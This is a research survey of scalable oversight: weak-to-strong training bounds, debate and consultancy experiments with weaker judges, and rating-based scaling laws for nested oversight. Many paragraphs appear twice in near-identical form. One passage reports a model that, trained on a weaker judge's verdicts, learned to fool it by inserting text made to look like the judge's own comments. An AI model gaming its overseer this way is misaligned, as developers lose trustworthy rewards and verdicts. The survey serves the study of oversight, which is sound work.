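Once the ceiling's error is below 0.19, every further improvement in the ceiling lowers the highest possible PGR and adds to the shortfall. The maximum is even lower when the supervisor is very weak. If the supervisor's error is 0.9 and the ceiling is perfect, PGR can't exceed 0.28.

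A chain of students, each supervising the next, also has this kind of limit. If the first supervisor has an error of 0.5, the proven minimum for the final student's error falls from 0.19 with a single student to 0.086 with a chain of any length. PGR can then be at most 0.83 when the ceiling model makes no errors.

The limit applies to students with any features, including pretrained ones, as long as the student couldn't fit the supervisor's labels better by scaling all its predictions down towards zero. This condition holds for early-stopped training that starts from zero, but not for finetuning that starts from an already useful predictor. Medvedev and colleagues give the example of a Chinese speaker whose teacher, who speaks no Chinese, explains how to pronounce the names of Chinese colleagues. The student already knows the pronunciation better than the teacher does, so the teacher's error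 doesn't limit how accurate the student can be.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, analyse linear regression and arrive at a similar contrast between better supervisors and larger students. If both models can represent the task fully, PGR approaches 1 as the supervisor's number of training examples, N, grows. The unrecovered share of the gap shrinks in proportion to N^(−Δ), apart from logarithms, with

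Δ = 2a / (b × (2a + 1))

Here a and b describe how quickly feature strength falls from the strongest feature to the weakest in the student and the supervisor, respectively. If both are 2, Δ is 0.4, and giving the supervisor ten times as much data cuts the unrecovered share by a factor of 2.5. Again, the fraction rises because the supervisor improves.

If the student can represent part of the task that the supervisor can't, the student stays below its ceiling even with unlimited weak labels. The shortfall is the error from missing that part. A larger student that can represent more of the task has a higher ceiling, but if the fixed supervisor can't represent the additional part, the shortfall grows by as much as the ceiling rises. This would produce the pattern in OpenAI's chess results, where the ceiling rose and the students' performance stayed flat.

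A supervisor can have such blind spots even when its average error is low. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* constructs a task with a large simple part and a small complex part that shrinks as the number of input dimensions grows. The supervisor learns only the simple part. Its error approaches zero, but even the best student reduces that error by no more than a constant factor, so PGR doesn't approach 1.

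### Where the two models' features overlap

The supervisor in Medvedev and colleagues' model makes mistakes because it is too small. Dong and colleagues study a supervisor that is good enough for the task but learned from a limited number of noisy labels. Its error is mostly variance, which depends on which examples it happened to get.

They assume that each model uses only a small number of feature dimensions for the task, its intrinsic dimension. Let w be this number for the supervisor, s for the student and o for the overlap between the two. The supervisor learns from n noisy labels and then labels N new examples for the student. The variances are proportional to

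supervisor: w / n

student: o / n + (s / N) × (w − o) / n

The student inherits all of the supervisor's variance in the features they both use. Where the supervisor uses features that the student doesn't, the supervisor's errors act like random noise in the student's training and largely average out. Dong and colleagues give the example of identifying a car's brand from a picture. If the supervisor relies on the car's shape and the student on the logo, the supervisor's mistakes about shapes have little to do with logos, so the student can't easily learn them.

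Suppose the supervisor uses 100 dimensions and the student 50, with an overlap of 20, and the student gets 5,000 weak labels. The student's variance is then about 21% of the supervisor's. With many more labels it approaches 20%, so if the ceiling's own error is negligible, PGR approaches

1 − o / w = 0.8

This account can explain why a larger student might recover more of the gap under the same supervisor. Earlier research found that stronger pretrained models tend to need fewer dimensions for a task. The overlap can't exceed the student's number of dimensions, so if a larger student needs only 10, the limit for PGR is at least 0.9. The shortfall also shrinks, because the supervisor's error hasn't changed. However, if larger models use features more like their supervisors', the overlap could grow and PGR could fall.

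All of this requires that both models can represent the task almost perfectly, with errors small compared to the label noise. That seems doubtful for the smallest supervisors on chess puzzles, for example.

### When the student's error falls at a faster rate

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) studies how quickly the two models' errors fall as the supervisor gets more correctly labelled examples. If an error is proportional to n^(−γ), where n is the number of these examples, a larger γ means it falls faster. Both models are random feature networks with a penalty on large weights, which limits how closely they fit noise.

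The student can have a larger exponent than its supervisor in two cases. If the supervisor's error is mostly variance, a student with the right size and penalty can always reduce it and improve the exponent. If the error is mostly bias, because the supervisor's features or penalty keep it from fitting the correct function, the student can improve the exponent only under narrower conditions. The student must have more features than the supervisor, but it can improve even when the supervisor's training labels have no noise.

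For a worked example of variance reduction, suppose that the strength of the features falls off as 1/k², where k is a feature's rank, and that the supervisor's penalty is too weak. Both models have as many features as training examples. For one choice of penalties and target, the theorems give

supervisor's error ∝ n^(−1/3)

student's error ∝ n^(−2/3)

Ignoring constants, 1,000 examples give the supervisor an error of 0.1 and the student an error of 0.01, so the PGR is at least 0.9. With a million examples, the errors are 0.01 and 0.0001 and the PGR is at least 0.99.

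The student here is no larger than its supervisor, but it does better because a stronger penalty keeps it from fitting the noise. A supervisor with the best settings would have reached the exponent of 2/3 by itself, and Wu, Chen and colleagues prove that no student can improve on such a supervisor's exponent. A PGR near 1 may therefore mean only that the supervisor was badly tuned. In the most extreme case, the supervisor's error doesn't fall at all with more data, while the student's falls at the best possible rate.

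The gain from lower bias also disappears when the student has unlimited weak labels. Medvedev and colleagues' student still gains in that case, but it relies on early stopping, which this analysis doesn't cover.

### Comparison with the observed trends

The theories agree best with the experiments when the supervisor improves. Most of them predict that the fraction then rises, as OpenAI found on language tasks and chess puzzles, but the predicted rise may be too steep. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replacing GPT-2 with a better supervisor on science questions narrowed the gap from about 28 points to 10, but PGR stayed at about 0.45. If the unclosed part of the gap had scaled as the whole gap to the power of 1.49, PGR would have risen to about 0.68, and an exponent of 2 would have raised it to about 0.81. The actual exponent was close to 1. This comparison is rough because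 the experiment measured accuracy, while the theoretical exponents describe squared errors close to zero.

When the student grows under a fixed supervisor, the theories differ on how the fraction changes, and so do the experiments. The lower bound and the blind spots imply that the fraction must eventually fall if the ceiling keeps improving, which is similar to the chess results. The overlap account allows the fraction to rise, as it did on language tasks. The largest language models also resemble the Chinese-speaking student, to whom the lower bound doesn't apply, because they could already do many of the tasks when prompted.

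Random feature networks can't represent this effect of pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models pretraining by starting the student roughly in the direction of the correct answer. Without pretraining, the student fails on hard tasks even with correct labels. Medvedev and colleagues' student needs no pretraining, but it has unlimited data and a target made of patterns that it learns quickly.

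In Yao and colleagues' analysis, the upper bound on the student's error first falls and then levels off. One part of the remaining error is proportional to the square of the supervisor's bias. Better pretraining helps the student reach this level but doesn't lower it.

Yao and colleagues tested this on reward modelling with 154 checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, with supervisors of about a billion parameters. Students built on the earliest checkpoints did worse than their supervisors. With later checkpoints, accuracy rose and then levelled off, as predicted. The main plots leave out the ceiling's accuracy, so they don't show how PGR changed.

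The supervisor's influence also remains when the features can change. Awano and Suzuki analyse a student that knows from pretraining roughly which features matter and learns the exact one from weak labels. The student can need far fewer examples than its supervisor did, but the supervisor's error still limits the accuracy their theorem guarantees.

The choice between squared error and accuracy may matter as much as any of these assumptions. Suppose the correct answers are +1 and −1, and a supervisor gets the sign wrong at random 40% of the time. Its squared error is lowest, at 0.96, if it answers +0.2 or −0.2. A student that can't reproduce the random mistakes learns the average label, which is 0.04 with the correct sign. Its squared error is 0.92, so with a perfect ceiling its PGR is only 0.04. But every sign is correct, so its accuracy is 100%, compared with the supervisor's 60%, and its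 PGR measured in accuracy is 1. The lower bound on squared error therefore doesn't limit PGR on OpenAI's yes-or-no questions.

This example works because the mistakes are random. The large gains in the theories also arise mostly when the student is slow to learn the supervisor's mistakes or can average them out, and OpenAI's students gained almost nothing when the mistakes were easy to imitate. The random-feature results assume that training stops at the best moment. Developers can't find that moment without correct labels, so real students will usually recover less of the gap than the formulas predict.

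When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, mainly by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing one, the judge became more accurate. Debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, and this advantage grew with their skill. In consultancy, greater persuasiveness mostly helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer, and the judge's accuracy fell.

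The floor and ceiling both change with the judge. Across a range of judge models, accuracy with the full story rose with the judge's ability, but accuracy under consultancy hardly did, so consultancy closed a smaller fraction of the gap for better judges. In the chess results, too, the ceiling rose while the students' scores stayed flat. Debate's lead over consultancy grew as judges improved.

Consultancy did poorly partly because the judge was too easily persuaded. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, note that Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. The consultants argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases, so a judge that always agreed would score 50%. Arnesen and colleagues first finetuned a judge to agree less readily, then trained an 8-billion-parameter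 model either to win debates or to persuade the judge as a consultant. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points, and consultancy training made no clear difference.

The judge scored 68% with one consultant, 75% with two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, and 77% with a debate. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from showing the judge a case for each answer, rather than from rebuttal.

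### Judges who lack ability

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks. In three, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were always Gemini 1.5 Pro, and four models served as judges.

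In the successful pairings, judges did so in 91–100% of their correct verdicts when a critic was present. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. No human checked these reviews, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop for gpt-oss is large.

In one gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special case for zero and approved it with 99% confidence. Faced with a similar objection, a judge in the larger Qwen pairing worked through the critic's claim itself, traced an input that neither debater had mentioned, and correctly rejected the program.

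Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so we can't tell from the experiment whether either one alone would be enough. A judge that never checks anything might still gain by believing a much better critic, but it would have no protection against a dishonest one. Elasky and colleagues also say that five pairings don't establish a general law. The successful pairings involved the most capable models, and the puzzles were harder than the programming problems, so other differences in ability could explain part of the result.

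Compared with consultancy, debate reduced the share of trials in which the judge approved a wrong solution by 7 to 10 percentage points in the successful pairings, without making the judge reject many more correct ones. This matters for training because, if these verdicts served as rewards, approving a wrong solution would teach the model to produce more like it.

Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening assessment. Leaving out the later speeches changed 1–6% of the verdicts in the successful pairings and had no measurable effect on the score. This fits Arnesen and colleagues' finding that rebuttal adds little.

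In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems. They used verdicts from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward and kept the judge fixed throughout.

Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as it learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting text written to look like the judge's own comments. With a critic trained alongside it, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on rewards from an automatic answer checker reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the answer checker.

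This 45% isn't comparable with PGR in weak-to-strong training, where the supervisor's own score is the floor. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems itself, and measured from that floor, training without a critic recovered 56% of the gap and debate recovered 76%. The peak scores also understate debate's advantage, since developers without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

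The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, which made it easier to fool. Letting the first model answer the critic's objections improved the weakened judge's accuracy, bringing it close to the normal judge's accuracy in debates without this extra turn. In preliminary experiments, the extra turn did not help the normal judge.

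A model that has less time to think may still be able to follow an argument that a much smaller model can't, which could explain why this result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that very weak judges gain nothing. The critics were also limited to 150 words. Without a limit, they won almost every debate by writing at length, which swayed the judge whether or not they were right.

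## Debate: how much a weaker judge gains from stronger models

Weak-to-strong training uses flawed labels and is designed to keep the student from learning all the mistakes in them, while debate is meant to produce better labels. Two capable models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks one. Each debater has a reason to point out flaws in the other's argument, and checking one specific flaw should be easier for the judge than solving the whole problem. In consultancy, which most studies use for comparison, a single model argues for one answer without an opponent.

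The gap-closed fraction works as before, with the judge's accuracy in place of the student's:

f = (accuracy with help − accuracy alone) / (ceiling − accuracy alone)

The right ceiling depends on why the judge needs help. If the judge lacks information, such as a story that only the debaters can read, researchers can measure the ceiling by giving it the story. If the judge lacks ability, no document will bring it up to the debaters' level, so researchers have to use another ceiling, such as the debaters' accuracy or a perfect score. Missing information is easier to study, but it is a poor model of supervising a more capable system, because a judge that lacks only the text could answer most questions after reading it.

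### Judges who lack information

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and debated for three rounds. The judge saw the question, two possible answers and the debate, but not the story. Debaters could quote from the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine.

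| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | Ceiling | Fraction (consultancy) | Fraction (debate) | Shortfall after debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 75.6% | 92.5% | 0.13 | 0.62 | 16.9 |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 1 |

The human fraction of 0.97 is uncertain because Khan and colleagues didn't test people with the full story, as they did the model. The 89% ceiling is instead the published score for the dataset's annotators on its hard questions. The researchers expect the true ceiling to be higher because they kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly. Their judges also had only two answers to choose from, which could raise it further. With a ceiling of 95%, debate would have closed 80% of the gap, and with a ceiling of 100%, 70%. Debate could therefore have left people 1 to 12 points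 below the ceiling.

Both the floor and the ceiling are the judge's own scores, so they stay the same when only the debaters change, and the fraction and the shortfall must improve or worsen together. When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, mainly by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing one, the judge became more accurate. Debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, and this advantage grew with their skill. In consultancy, persuasiveness mostly helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer, and the judge's accuracy fell.

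Changing the judge also changes the floor and ceiling. Across several judge models, accuracy under consultancy hardly rose with the judge's ability, but accuracy with the full story rose more, so consultancy closed a smaller fraction of the gap for better judges. This resembles the chess results, where the ceiling rose and the students' scores stayed flat. Debate's lead over consultancy grew as judges improved.

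Consultancy did poorly partly because the judge was gullible. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, note that the judge in the earlier study agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. The consultants argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases, so a judge that always agreed would score 50%. Arnesen and colleagues first finetuned a judge to be less agreeable, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model either to win debates or to persuade the judge as a consultant. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points, but consultancy training made no clear difference.

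They also tested how much the exchange between debaters matters. The judge scored 68% with one consultant, 75% with two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, and 77% with a debate. Seeing a case for each answer therefore accounted for seven of the nine points that debate gained over a single consultant, and rebuttal added the other two.

### Judges who lack ability

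*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks. In three of them, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater in the main experiments, and four models served as judges.

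On tasks where the article was hidden from the judges, every judge did better with debate than alone except the weakest, Gemma 7B, which gained nothing. All the judges did better still when they could read the article, so debate closed only part of the gap.

On the five text tasks without hidden information, the results were much less encouraging:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
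|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | worse |

Kenton and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, the judges most relevant to supervising stronger models, gained little or nothing. The one positive result is fairly weak evidence because it is one of several comparisons.

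If the ceiling is the debaters' own accuracy, about 84% on these tasks, the fraction of the gap closed is undefined when Gemini 1.5 Pro is the judge, because the floor and ceiling are the same score. Debate can still lower the judge's accuracy, since one debater always argues for the wrong answer and may talk the judge out of the right one. The researchers also suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers train them mostly to answer questions directly.

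More persuasive debaters raised accuracy in this study too, but only slightly. On the text tasks without a hidden article, the choice of debating model made little difference.

### The critic has to be better than the judge

An experiment from May 2026 gives a more specific account of when debate helps. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used 976 programming problems and the 120 abstract visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The judge could see the whole problem. Each trial had four steps:

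1. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution.
2. A second copy of the same model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether it is correct.
3. The proposer and the critic each argue for their position in two rounds of speeches.
4. The weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct.

In their version of consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge can't get a high score by approving everything. The gains below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

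| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debaters' solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Debate's gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |

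A simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain for the larger Qwen pairing to 7.3 points, so gains for the three successful pairings range from about 7 to 16 points. The gains for gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen pairing aren't distinguishable from zero, though the experiment could have missed effects smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

Debate succeeded in the pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, as the study's error rates show. The difference in solve rates didn't predict the gain. It was 8.5 points for the larger Qwen pairing and 8.7 for gpt-oss, but the gains were 14.0 and 1.4. The fractions below are calculated from the error rates, once with a perfect judge as the ceiling and once with the critic's own accuracy.

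| Judge | Judge's error from the solution alone | Critic's error | Judge's error after debate | Fraction (perfect ceiling) | Fraction (critic as ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 21.7% | 10.7% | 12.1% | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 16.7% | 20.3% | 16.9% | −0.01 | no gap |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.1% | 23.7% | 22.4% | 0.11 | gap too small |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.0% | 21.9% | 19.3% | 0.48 | 1.17 |
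| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2% | 9.1% | 8.3% | 0.66 | 1.05 |

In the three successful pairings, the judge became about as accurate as the critic. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge, and the gpt-oss critic was worse than its judge.

Elasky and colleagues add a second condition, that the judge must check the critic's claims. They had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. In the successful pairings, judges had done some checking in 91–100% of their correct verdicts when a critic was present. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. No human verified these reviews, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop for gpt-oss-20B is large.

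In one gpt-oss debate, the critic pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge replied that the program had a special case for zero, which it didn't, and approved it with 99% confidence. In a debate with the larger Qwen pairing, the judge worked through the critic's objection itself, traced an input that neither debater had tried, and correctly rejected the program.

Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough. A judge that never checks anything might still gain by accepting a much better critic's claims, but it would have no protection against a dishonest critic. The paper also states that five pairings don't establish a general law. The successful pairings involved the most capable models, and the puzzles were harder than the programming problems, so other differences in ability could explain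 part of the result.

In the successful pairings, the share of trials in which the judge approved a wrong solution was 7 to 10 percentage points lower with debate than with consultancy, and the judge did not reject many more correct solutions. This matters for training because, if the verdicts were used as rewards, approving a wrong solution would teach the model to produce more like it.

Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening assessment. Leaving out the later speeches changed 1–6% of the verdicts in the successful pairings and made no measurable difference to the score. This fits the earlier finding that rebuttal adds little.

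### What happens when the judge improves

Elasky and colleagues also gave the transcripts from the larger Qwen pairing to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. They repeated the test with the simpler prompt, which omits the instructions to distrust the proposer and to verify everything independently.

The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The fraction of the gap closed uses the judge's score from the solution alone as the floor and 100 as the ceiling. Small mismatches in the leads come from rounding.

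| Judge and prompt | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate | Lead over consultancy | Fraction | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 | 0.51 | 16.7 |
| 35B, simpler | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 | 0.40 | 15.3 |
| 122B, original | 80.1 | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 | 0.18 | 16.3 |
| 122B, simpler | 78.8 | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 | 0.24 | 16.1 |

With the original prompt, the fraction of the gap closed fell from 0.51 with the weaker judge to 0.18 with the better one, but the shortfall hardly changed. The fraction fell because the better judge needed less help, so there was a smaller gap to close. A developer who looked only at the fraction would think debate had stopped working, even though the verdicts were as good as before.

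The debate scores are probably flat because the critic limits them. The critic's own macro-F1, calculated from its error rates, is about 86, and all four debate scores are just below that. A better judge doesn't help much if it mostly adopts the same critic's assessment. To reduce the remaining shortfall, developers would need a better critic or a judge that can catch the critic's mistakes.

With the simpler prompt, the smaller judge did better without a critic, which removed about half of the original 14-point lead. The skeptical instructions in the original prompt had apparently led it to reject correct solutions. Part of any measured gain from debate may therefore come from a prompt that makes the judge worse when it works alone. On gpt-oss, though, the simpler prompt lowered the scores.

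### Letting the models resolve their disagreement

Very weak judges may do better if the stronger models first try to resolve their disagreement with each other. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked two strong models to find the point their disagreement depended on and allowed them to change their answers. The researchers took questions from three expert-level benchmarks and kept only 620 cases in which exactly one of the two models was initially right.

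Two weak judges averaged 19.6% accuracy alone, 49.2% with debate, 57.0% with two independent consultants and 62.1% with disagreement resolution. If the ceiling is 100% accuracy, debate closed 37% of the gap and disagreement resolution closed 53%.

These fractions exaggerate how much the arguments helped the judges. One of the two proposed answers was always right, so a judge choosing between them at random would score 50%, and the judges did no better than that on average after debate. One of the two judges, Gemma-3-4B, scored between 41% and 52% after debate on every benchmark and with both pairs of debaters. Most of the apparent gain came from narrowing the options to two. Measured from a 50% baseline, debate closed none of the gap and disagreement resolution closed about a quarter.

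Jiang and colleagues also compared judges of different strength for one of the two pairs of models. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate was better by about 3 points with the stronger ones. This is probably because the judge has so little to do in disagreement resolution. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted their shared answer almost every time.

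The result therefore depends mainly on the stronger models. A judge that always trusted the more accurate of the two would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than disagreement resolution did. The method also assumes that both models are honestly looking for the right answer, which is one of the things oversight has to check.

### Training with a weaker judge

Most of these experiments use debate only to judge answers. Training a model on the verdicts is a harder test of the judge, because the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. The judge stayed fixed throughout training.

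Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as it learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting text made to look like the judge's comments. With a critic trained alongside it, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on rewards from an automatic answer checker reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the checker's rewards.

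This 45% isn't comparable with PGR in weak-to-strong training, where the supervisor's own score is the floor. If the floor is the 66.7% of problems the judge could solve itself, training without a critic recovered 56% of the gap and debate recovered 76%. The peak scores also understate debate's advantage, because developers without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, which made it easier to fool. Letting the first model answer the critic's objections raised accuracy to nearly what the normal judge had achieved without this extra turn. Preliminary experiments showed no benefit from the extra turn with the normal judge.

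A model that has less time to think may still be able to follow an argument that a much smaller model can't, which could explain why this result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that very weak judges gain nothing. The critics could also write at most 150 words. Without a limit, they won almost every debate because the judge favoured longer arguments.

### Does debate help most at intermediate gaps?

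A judge plausibly gains most from debaters somewhat more capable than itself, because debaters no better than the judge have little to add and the judge may not be able to follow those that are far ahead. The 2024 results of Kenton and colleagues on text tasks without hidden information fit this pattern, with losses when the capability gap was smallest and largest and a small gain in between, but the gain was clear for only one judge.

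There is fairly good evidence that debate's advantage shrinks when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is small. The advantage nearly disappeared when Elasky and colleagues upgraded their judge to match the debaters, and it became a disadvantage when Gemini 1.5 Pro judged debates between copies of itself.

The evidence conflicts when the debaters are much stronger than the judge. Gemma 7B and Gemma-3-4B gained little or nothing from judging such debates. But Gemini 3 Flash, which solved only an eighth of the puzzles on its own, gained 14 points from debaters that solved five times as many. Checking a proposed solution to one of these puzzles against the given examples may be much easier than finding it.

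How much a judge gains from debate probably depends less on the gap in solve rates than on how much better the critic is than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and on how well the judge can check the critic's claims. If the debaters stay the same and the judge gets weaker, the critic's lead usually grows while the judge gets worse at checking, so the gain could peak at an intermediate gap. That gap would differ by task, depending on how hard checking is.

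A proper test would need the same debaters and many judges of increasing ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) partly does this by keeping the debater the same and measuring each judge's accuracy on the topic before the debate. Its title suggests that judges also differ in how well they use the debate.

The studies are hard to place on a single curve because their designs differ. Hiding a text from the judge guarantees that the debaters have something useful to add. Assigning consultants the wrong answer half the time makes consultancy easy to beat. When Kenton and colleagues let the stronger model choose which answer to defend, judges on the hidden-article tasks were more accurate with a consultant than with a debate, but debate made them much better at noticing when the stronger model had chosen the wrong answer.

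In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the critic could agree with the proposer, and both could win. A commenter on the forum post *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that this was closer to assisted grading than to adversarial debate, and the person who replied agreed that it wasn't adversarial. A critic that can win by misleading the judge might be much less helpful, even if it is far better than the judge at spotting mistakes.

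## Oversight success as a function of the rating gap

The debate studies describe their judges and debaters by solve rates, sizes or model names, so their capability gaps aren't measured on a common scale. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) puts many models on one scale by treating oversight as a contest between rated players. A weaker overseer tries to keep a stronger model in check, and the difference between their ratings gives the overseer's chance of winning.

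### From ratings to success rates

The model uses Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. Only differences between ratings matter. As *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) explains, adding the same number of points to every player leaves all predictions unchanged. If d is the overseen model's rating minus the overseer's, then

overseer's success rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(d / 400))

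Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten.

| Overseer's deficit | Odds against the overseer | Success rate | Success rate after closing half the deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 24% | 36% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 9% | 24% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 1% | 9% |

A success rate has a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100% for every pair of players, whereas the floor and ceiling of the fraction of the gap closed (PGR) depend on the supervisor and the student. The absolute shortfall in a success rate is the failure rate, so a falling success rate always means a growing shortfall.

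As with test scores, closing a constant fraction of a growing gap isn't enough. In the last column, the overseer always closes half of its rating deficit, yet its success rate still falls as the deficit grows.

An overseer needs a large rating lead to be highly reliable. To fail only once in 10,000 contests, it would have to be rated about 1,600 points above the model it oversees. For comparison, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a forum post about the paper, mentions the US limit for nuclear reactors, which is less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation.

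### General capability and skill at one task

Each model has a general rating and, for each oversight task, one rating as the overseer and another as the overseen model. Engels and colleagues took the general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. For the task ratings, they had models compete in both roles and calculated the ratings that best fit the results.

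The predicted curve of task rating against general rating has three parts. It starts with a plateau, because models below some level of general capability can't do the task at all. Task skill then rises linearly with general capability until it reaches a second plateau, where models already do the task about as well as possible. All three parts appeared in a counting game in which players take turns adding a number from one to four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player kept an advantage on the upper plateau, so even two very capable players can have unequal chances if the task favours one role.

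On the sloped part, the two roles' task ratings can rise at different rates. Suppose the overseer and the overseen model start with equal task ratings and both gain 200 points of general rating. If the overseer's task rating rises by 1 point for each general point and the overseen model's by 0.5, the overseer ends up 100 points ahead, and its success rate rises from 50% to 64%. With the slopes reversed, it falls to 36%. If the overseer stays the same while the overseen model improves, any positive slope for the overseen model lowers the overseer's success rate.

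Debate had the most favourable slopes. The judge's rating rose with general capability but the debaters' rating didn't, and the pattern was similar on all four question sets. In these results, a more capable judge is more accurate, and stronger debaters don't make a fixed judge less accurate. This fits the earlier experiments in which more persuasive debaters helped the judge or made little difference.

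The flat line for debaters may be partly due to the design. The same model argued both sides, so a more capable model strengthened the cases for both the right and wrong answers. Tasks where the overseen model works only against the overseer lack this balance.

### Chained oversight

A developer who trusts only a weak overseer could use it to check a slightly stronger model, then use that model to check a stronger one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. It resembles bootstrapping in the chess experiments, but here the whole chain counts as a failure if any step fails.

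Write D for the total gap in general rating, n for the number of equal steps and A for the overseer's advantage, meaning its lead in task rating over an overseen model of the same general capability. If both slopes are 1, then

chain's success rate = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A) / 400))]^n

More steps make each contest easier but add more chances to fail. The table shows both effects for a total gap of 400 points.

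| Steps | Gap per step | Success per step (300-point advantage) | Chain's success (300-point advantage) | Chain's success (no advantage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 36% | 36% | 9% |
| 2 | 200 | 64% | 41% | 6% |
| 3 | 133 | 72% | 38% | 3% |
| 4 | 100 | 76% | 33% | 2% |

Two steps are best with the advantage, though they add only 5 percentage points to the success rate. Without it, the overseer is more likely to lose than win at every step, so each additional step lowers the chain's chance of success. Even for very large advantages, the best number of steps is at most about one per 174 points of the total gap.

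Chaining also helps only if weaker models are easier to oversee. If the overseen model's task rating doesn't rise with general capability, as in debate, the first step is as hard as overseeing the final model directly, and each further step can only add another chance of failure.

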